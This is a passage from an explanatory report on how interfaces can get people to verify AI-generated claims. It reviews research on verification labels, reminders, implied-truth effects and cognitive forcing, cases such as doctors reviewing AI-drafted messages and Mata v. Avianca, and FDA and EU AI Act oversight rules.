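**A recommendation is no further verified than its least verified necessary claim.** A claim is necessary if the recommendation would not follow without it. With the statuses ranked from unchecked through automatically checked to verified, the rule is:

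Highest possible status of a recommendation = lowest status among its necessary claims

While a claim is under review, the system treats it as having its earlier status. If a person rejects a necessary claim, the recommendation loses part of its support, and the system should block the recommendation until someone revises it.

The rule sets only an upper limit, because a recommendation can be a poor conclusion from true claims. Somebody also has to verify that the recommendation follows from the claims and decide which claims are necessary. For example, the year the supplier was founded could stay unchecked without limiting the recommendation's status. If the company would accept either an audit or a customer's inspection, neither is necessary alone, so the better verified of the two should count.

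The combined confidence score for several claims can be lower than the score of any one of them. If three necessary claims each have a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%.

### The supplier recommendation under these rules

The table follows the three claims and the recommendation to approve the supplier, assuming that all three claims are necessary.

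| Event | Certificate | Audit | Recalls | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes its answer | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Software compares the claims with the documents | Automatically checked: supported | Automatically checked: contradicted | Automatically checked: not found | At most automatically checked |
| The buyer reads the certificate | Verified | Automatically checked: contradicted | Automatically checked: not found | At most automatically checked |
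| The buyer reads the auditor's notice | Verified | Rejected | Automatically checked: not found | Blocked |
| The supplier uploads a new certificate | Unchecked | Rejected | Automatically checked: not found | Blocked |

After the second event, the recommendation and all three claims have the same status, even though the software has found evidence against one claim and nothing about another. The status records only that a check took place, so the interface also has to show the verdict. A buyer who saw only "automatically checked" would miss the most useful result, which is the evidence against one of the claims.

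The buyer can't unblock the recommendation by rewording the audit claim. The buyer could immediately verify a new claim, "The 2025 audit is postponed", from the notice, but that claim would not support approval. The buyer would have to wait for the audit or recommend something else, such as a conditional approval.

A company could catch omissions such as the expired insurance policy by listing in advance the claims that every supplier file needs. The claim "insurance is current" would then appear as unchecked even if the assistant had left it out.

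### Reminders to verify

None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compared tested a "to be verified" label on individual claims. The closest ones tested general warnings, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, and explicit statements that a system has no data on a question.

General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that they have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Skitka similarly found that adding "Verify" to every directive made no difference.

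More specific cues seem to work better, though there is less evidence about them. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved error checking and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. The buyer, for example, might see "to be verified: this assistant often misses recalls". Statements that no data exist also changed what people did, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's chatbot would make them unprompted.

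Bo and colleagues found the most favourable result for a general reminder, which they tested alongside the highlighting of uncertain words. About 100 people saw the same reminder after every piece of advice: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The reminder also included a warning that the assistant might not know their full context. The table gives results for the law school logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

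| Measure | Ordinary advice | Advice with the reminder | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 66% | 71% | 0.2 |
| Kept own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 56% | 0.05 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 0.04 |

The ratio is how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, so a value of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. Of the three designs, only the reminder raised the ratio significantly. With the reminder, people's confidence also rose less when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice.

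The evidence is still weak. The experiment included 12 comparisons of this ratio (three designs, each with one analysis of the logic questions and three of the bean estimates), so a single result at *p* = 0.04 could easily be chance. In the bean task, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio under any of the three definitions of reliance. It also had no significant effect on performance in either task.

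Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder can't have worked by sending them to another document. People can verify advice on a logic question by rereading the passage, because everything they need is on the screen, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans. This may be why the reminder seemed to help only with logic, though the experiment didn't test that explanation and the advice about beans was also longer. If the explanation is right, a label on the audit claim should work better with the notice open beside it than with a link to the notice.

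### A reminder combined with source labels

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a similar reminder with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. They recruited participants at community sites, in clinic waiting areas and through groups on WeChat, a messaging app. All of them saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about an everyday service or travel decision and one about sleep and daytime tiredness.

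Half of the participants saw screenshots with a row of source labels and a short panel below the answer. The labels had names such as "authoritative source A". The panel contained a warning that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit the reader's circumstances, and advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | With source labels and reminder |
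|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Comprehension (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% |

The rise in the intention to verify and the fall in perceived trustworthiness were both statistically significant, but the difference in opening source information was not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of opening it were 1.76 times as high with the additions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.27, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The raw percentages would narrowly pass a simple significance test, but 30% of the people who saw the additions had been to college, compared with 14% of the others, and the adjusted analysis accounts for this difference.

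Opening the source information is also weak evidence of checking. In both groups, it appeared below the survey questions as a small item that expanded into a brief, neutral panel. Yu and colleagues treat opening it as a sign of curiosity about sources, not as verification.

The intention scores may be inflated because people who had read the panel knew which answers sounded responsible. The survey asked about almost the same actions the panel had just recommended, including using authoritative sources and consulting professionals.

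About a third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who read the screen aloud if necessary. Among the 134 people who answered alone, the intention to verify was 4.50 without the additions and 4.70 with them, and the adjusted interval for the difference included zero. For the people who had help, the published averages imply scores of about 4.22 without the additions and 4.76 with them. The additions therefore seem to have had more than twice the effect when another person was present. With only 66 people in that group, this could be chance. It could also be because hearing a warning read aloud is quite different from noticing it on a screen, and some people may have wanted to give the interviewer a sensible answer.

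The experiment can't show whether the additions help people catch errors, because the chatbot's answers contained none. Yu and colleagues report better "trust calibration", but their index only compares people's intention to rely on the answers with their intention to verify them. They acknowledge that lower reliance on accurate answers may partly be undertrust.

Participants saw either both the source labels and the reminder or neither, so their effects can't be separated. Yu and colleagues kept the labels generic to avoid implying that real citations supported the answer, but "authoritative source A" still suggests that some authority agrees with it. Invalid references raised trust in earlier experiments, so the labels may have made the answers look more credible while the reminder made them look less credible. A supplier file would need to show the actual source and the actual status of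 the check.

### What happens when the warning is always there

People can learn to ignore a warning if the problem it warns about rarely occurs. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and expect fixed disclaimers to lose their effect over long use, but they didn't measure this. Their participants each saw four pieces of advice, and the median session lasted less than ten minutes. Yu and colleagues showed each person two screenshots on one occasion, so neither experiment measured the effect of a warning after a month of use.

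The concern is still reasonable. Suppose the buyer has 20 supplier files with three claims each, and every claim starts with a "to be verified" label. If 10% of the claims are wrong, checking all 60 at five minutes each takes five hours, and 54 of them turn out to be true.

A status label has an advantage over a fixed disclaimer because it disappears once someone checks the claim. The buyer can see how much has been checked and what is left. But if nobody has time for the checks, the labels stay and act as a fixed disclaimer. The software's verdicts can help the buyer decide which claims to check first.

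Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. This would make each disclaimer more informative, but answers without one might look safer than they are.

### How unlabelled claims gain credibility

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that side effect with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election. The other participants saw no tags.

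The tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also raised the ratings of untagged headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The researchers asked some of the people who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, and 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

Both effects were small, and the increase for untagged headlines was about a third the size of the decrease for tagged ones. If those sizes stayed the same, a platform would have to tag more than about a quarter of its false headlines before average belief in them fell. The sizes would probably change, though, because readers can infer more from a missing tag if they think fact-checkers have looked at most headlines.

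That inference can be quite rational. Suppose a share *p* of headlines is true, fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines without making mistakes, and they tag only the false ones. Then:

Chance that an untagged headline is true = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

In the second experiment, half of the headlines were true, and the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. By the formula, the chance that an untagged headline was true is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%. Of the 20 untagged headlines, 16 were true. People were right to think better of untagged headlines as a group, but they also thought better of the four that were false.

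In this experiment, 1,568 participants indicated whether they would consider sharing each headline, and some false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp. The stamp reduced the proportion of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, but the proportion rose to 36.2% for false headlines without a stamp.

A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines as well. A missing stamp now meant that nobody had checked the headline, so it was no longer a good sign. The implied truth effect reversed slightly, with people a little less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headline had a stamp.

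An interface that put "to be verified" only on claims without a source would risk the same effect. The recall claim would get the label, but the audit claim would have a link and no label, so a buyer might conclude that someone had verified it. Labelling every unverified claim avoids this, and marking the others "verified" removes any doubt about what a missing label means. However, this puts more labels on the screen, which could cause alarm fatigue sooner. Labels can also be lost when the buyer pastes the recommendation into an email, leaving the recipient with no sign that anything is unchecked.

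*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* later found a similar effect in two survey experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. When only some of the AI-generated images had a label, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Those labels showed where an image came from, and Pennycook's tags showed the result of a fact-check. A "to be verified" label shows that a claim has not been checked, so it is uncertain how far either result applies.

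### What readers take a label to mean

Readers may not distinguish a person's verdict from a program's as sharply as the five statuses do. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings on false posts from a crowd of users, the platform, fact-checkers and an AI. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI's warning was modestly more effective than those from the crowd and the platform. The warnings had less effect on sharing, and some had none. If people take a program's approval as seriously as its warnings, they will still treat a claim marked "automatically checked" as verified, which is a good reason to keep "to be verified" beside that label.

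Some readers may also take "to be verified" as a hint that the claim is false. Labels for AI-generated content can have a similar effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted these headlines even when they were true or a person had written them, because they assumed AI had done all the work. In the experiments with political posts, a label on the image made people believe the post less even when its claim was true. A buyer who reacted this way might reject the certificate claim without opening the certificate, which would add to underreliance.

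The evidence on AI labels is mixed, however. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists earlier experiments that found lower perceived accuracy or quality and others that found no significant effect. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports a study in which the label could instead lead people to see AI-generated claims as more factual.

People can also believe a label without acting on it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not affect how much the messages changed their views. A buyer could similarly accept that nobody has verified the audit claim and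 approve the supplier anyway.

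## Requiring a check before the output is accepted

Besides labelling a claim, an interface can block approval until the buyer takes another step, such as opening the auditor's notice or entering their own answer. Many of these designs are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision to make the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

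### What each design records

The table shows what a system could record under seven requirements, and how a buyer in a hurry could satisfy each one.

| Requirement | What the system can record | How to satisfy it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | The first answer and any later change | Enter a guess, then switch to the AI's answer |
| Wait for the AI's answer | That the time has passed | Do something else until it appears |
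| Ask for the AI's answer | A click on a button | Click it straight away every time |
| Answer questions about the output | The answers | Choose whatever sounds plausible |
| Open the evidence | A click, and how long the document was open | Open the notice and leave it unread |
| Tick a box that says "reviewed" | The tick and its time | Tick the box |
| Sign by name | The name and date | Rely on a colleague who seems to have checked |

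The first answer is probably the most informative of these records, because it shows whether the AI changed the person's mind and whether the change was for the better. But asking for one works best when people can form a view without help. If the buyer answered before opening any documents, they would be guessing whether the supplier passed its audit. Committing to an answer first also doesn't remove the AI's influence. Everyone in the hiring experiment decided first, and seeing the AI's reasoning still increased their agreement with it.

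A signature gives the signer a reason to check that the other requirements don't, but it looks the same whether or not they did.

### The original experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

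The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary interfaces showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI.

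| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary AI advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. When the researchers counted the choice of replacement as well as the choice of ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

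Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and about 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. These are rough estimates from rounded and adjusted averages, but the same trade-off appeared with highlighted words and displayed passages.

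The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another. This is a little surprising, since waiting 30 seconds takes much less effort than coming up with your own answer.

### How much people disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence that people disliked these designs is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. Ratings of the task's difficulty were almost identical.

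Better evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted their interface more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may partly reflect differences between people rather than designs, because someone who trusts AI advice has less reason to question it whatever the design.

The researchers also checked whether the effect of forcing varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct answers on the whole task from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. Only the first increase was significant. But on the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap may be smaller than the paper's summary suggests.

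### Questions about the AI's plan

More recent work has tried forcing people to think about particular parts of an output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five workplace writing tasks. For each task, an AI had produced a draft and a plan listing the steps it would take. Three of the five outputs contained planted errors.

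One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps in the plan. For example, if the supplier assistant's plan included "confirm the audit from the auditor's notices", a good answer would be that this step assumes the auditor publishes notices only after finishing an audit. Another group considered what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Participants then wrote feedback on the output, and the researchers judged whether they had spotted the error.

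Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the what-if questions, and the difference between the two was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper's abstract says that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but these results don't show that either set of questions reduced it compared with asking none.

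A second analysis, a regression that allowed for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. It gave the assumption group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback, although the group's raw accuracy was higher. It also found that people did better on outputs with errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse. Both conflicts would disappear if the regression had predicted inaccurate feedback, and the assumption questions would then have a significant advantage over no questions. That is only a guess, and until somebody resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

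Ghosh and colleagues found no detectable difference in workload between the four groups. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the what-if group had the highest overreliance. A company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably have picked the type with higher overreliance.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation. Showing the complete solution worked better still, so making people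 fill in the gaps had no advantage in that experiment.

These results give little information about time, but the time a fixed delay adds can be calculated. If the buyer has 20 supplier files with three claims each and has to wait 30 seconds for every claim, the waiting alone takes half an hour. The wait is as long for a claim that nobody doubts as for one that needs checking, and the buyer still hasn't read any evidence when it ends.

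### Inspecting and repairing the evidence in *VArify*

*VArify*, the system for questions about food, shows users the evidence during the delay. After the user asks a question, a panel summarises the facts retrieved from the system's database, and a graph displays them. The answer stays hidden until the user ticks a box to confirm that they have read the summary and checked the graph for mistakes.

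Lee and colleagues chose this order after watching five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for rows that agreed with it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

The user can also correct what the system retrieved. If the system has matched a word to the wrong database entry, the user can pick another match. The user can delete an irrelevant sub-question or remove a doubtful item, then have the system produce a new summary and answer. Most of the other designs only let people accept or reject the output.

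Six food-science researchers tried *VArify* in sessions of about an hour. One found that the system had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After correcting the match and rerunning the question, this participant got more of the relevant evidence. The same participant doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin and opened the source excerpt, which described an experiment where researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries.

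The required step had mixed results. One participant said they explored the graph before ticking the box. The delay confused another because the summary didn't seem related to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The system records the same tick whether the user studied the graph or just wanted the answer.

This evaluation can't show whether *VArify* improves verification. It had no comparison interface or planted errors, and the researchers did not measure time or workload. Lee and colleagues don't claim that it reduces overreliance. Much of the successful checking also depended on what participants already knew. Someone who didn't know what blueberries contain would have had little reason to open that excerpt.

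Repair also creates a risk, because the system doesn't check whether an edit is correct. A buyer keen to approve the supplier could remove the auditor's notice as irrelevant and get a recommendation with no contradicting evidence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that wrong edits can reinforce what the user already expected. They also warn that a user who trusts the opening summary, which a language model writes, may miss whatever it left out.

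### Why a recorded visit does not show verification

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides good evidence against counting a visit to a source as a check, which companies may be tempted to do because visits are easy to record. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited during the task.

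Eighty-seven percent of participants used a checking tool at least once across six questions. That figure includes roughly 15% whose only check was to send more messages to the chatbot whose answer was in doubt. About 28% of participants never opened an outside source.

People still relied too much on the chatbot. After adjustment for the other measures, their odds of choosing the right answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better answers, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong.

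One likely reason is how the researchers chose the wrong answers. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes said the mosquito. Someone who searched for the deadliest animal could easily find pages that named the mosquito, even though mosquitoes kill by spreading disease. Yazan and colleagues also found that participants mostly looked for agreement between sources, and suggest that one matching source was often sufficient.

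Some of the measured overreliance may have been reasonable disagreement. One question was about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer marked correct was 2009, when France did so. The chatbot's answer of 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for access, was counted as wrong. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that sources disagreed more on this question than on any other.

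The extension recorded which page was active but not what people read or did there. The same address could therefore be logged whether a participant made a careful comparison, glanced at the heading or left the page open while doing something else. Similarly, a record that someone opened the auditor's notice doesn't show whether they read it.

People's accounts of their checking don't match the records very well either. In written comments, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked in some circumstances and not in others. But 82 people had visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Checking seems to depend more on the person's habits than on the particular answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit outside sources and more likely to question the same chatbot.

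Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools because people who visited more of them answered more accurately, but their own data make this advice doubtful. The benefit was significant when the chatbot was right but not when it was wrong, which is when a check matters most. People who generally used more AI tools did better, but the same person did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

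The setting probably encouraged checking. Every question came with a search button, and participants had installed software they knew was tracking them. People unwilling to install it had dropped out, so everyday users may check less or differently.

A system could ask reviewers for something harder to supply without reading the source, such as the new audit date from the notice or the sentence that settles the claim. That would be better evidence of a check than a click, though an assistant could fill in the field, and a person can copy the right sentence and still misjudge it. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to plant errors and count how many they correct.

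### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues simulated this kind of required check with primary care doctors in a study published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Some clinics use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and presses "send", so the interface already requires a professional to approve every message.

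*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by PcMED Project, describes a study in which 20 doctors each saw 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 doctors missed each one. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 doctors (65% to 75%) sent each faulty draft without adequately correcting it. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

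For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without edits. On these figures, another four to eight changed the draft but did not fix its error. A log of edits would have shown those doctors revising the text. Nevertheless, three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

If 5% of an assistant's drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss errors at the same rate, 65% to 75%, three or four of every 100 messages would reach patients with a serious error and a doctor's name on them. In the cost-of-checking inequality, the doctors' chance of finding an error would be 25% to 35%, compared with the 80% assumed for the buyer.

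The rates are uncertain because they come from 20 doctors and four errors. The doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for these replies, although taking part in a study could have made them more careful. The published summaries also give no comparison with replies that doctors wrote themselves, so they don't show how many errors the AI added.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live trials, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all of the drafts needed editing. This is some reassurance that doctors in real clinics don't simply press "send", but the simulation shows that a doctor can edit a draft and still leave the dangerous part in.

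### A signature on invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in June 2023, a lawyer's signature failed as a check on ChatGPT's output. A passenger had sued the airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a document that cited several judgments ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. Because he was not admitted to practise in that court, a colleague signed the document, but the colleague had not read the judgments.

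The process therefore had a check and a signature, but neither involved looking up a case. The check relied on the same system that had produced the error, as it did for the participants who only questioned the same chatbot again. The signer trusted a colleague he had known for years, which is natural in an office.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, so signing without that inquiry breaches the rule. The judge also criticised the lawyers for standing by the cases after the airline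 and the court had questioned whether they existed.

Rule 11 doesn't apply to the buyer, but a company could give a signature the same meaning by specifying what the signer must compare before signing. The threat of a penalty doesn't seem to be enough on its own, given how many cases are in the public database of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings.

### What the rules ask of interfaces

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling users, in plain language, what the software is for, what information it uses,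 how it reaches its recommendations and how the developer validated it. It also recommends showing users when relevant patient information is missing.

This condition requires the software to let a professional review the basis for a recommendation, but not to withhold the recommendation until they have done so or to record that they have. The evidence on sources and displayed reasoning suggests that many people won't review the basis when they can, and that some will find the recommendation more convincing because the basis is shown.

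Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. Developers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

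Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since explaining the bias to people only partly helped in Skitka's experiments. Users could still approve everything even if every screen warned them about it. Article 14 requires effective oversight as a whole, so a warning alone would be a weak way to comply, but the Act doesn't prescribe any of the forcing designs in the table.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The supplier assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the buyer's company would have to set its own requirements.

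Article 14 comes closest to requiring a check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer missed 70% of errors, about as many as the doctors did, two independent reviewers would still both miss 49%. They would probably both miss more if the second could see the first one's approval.
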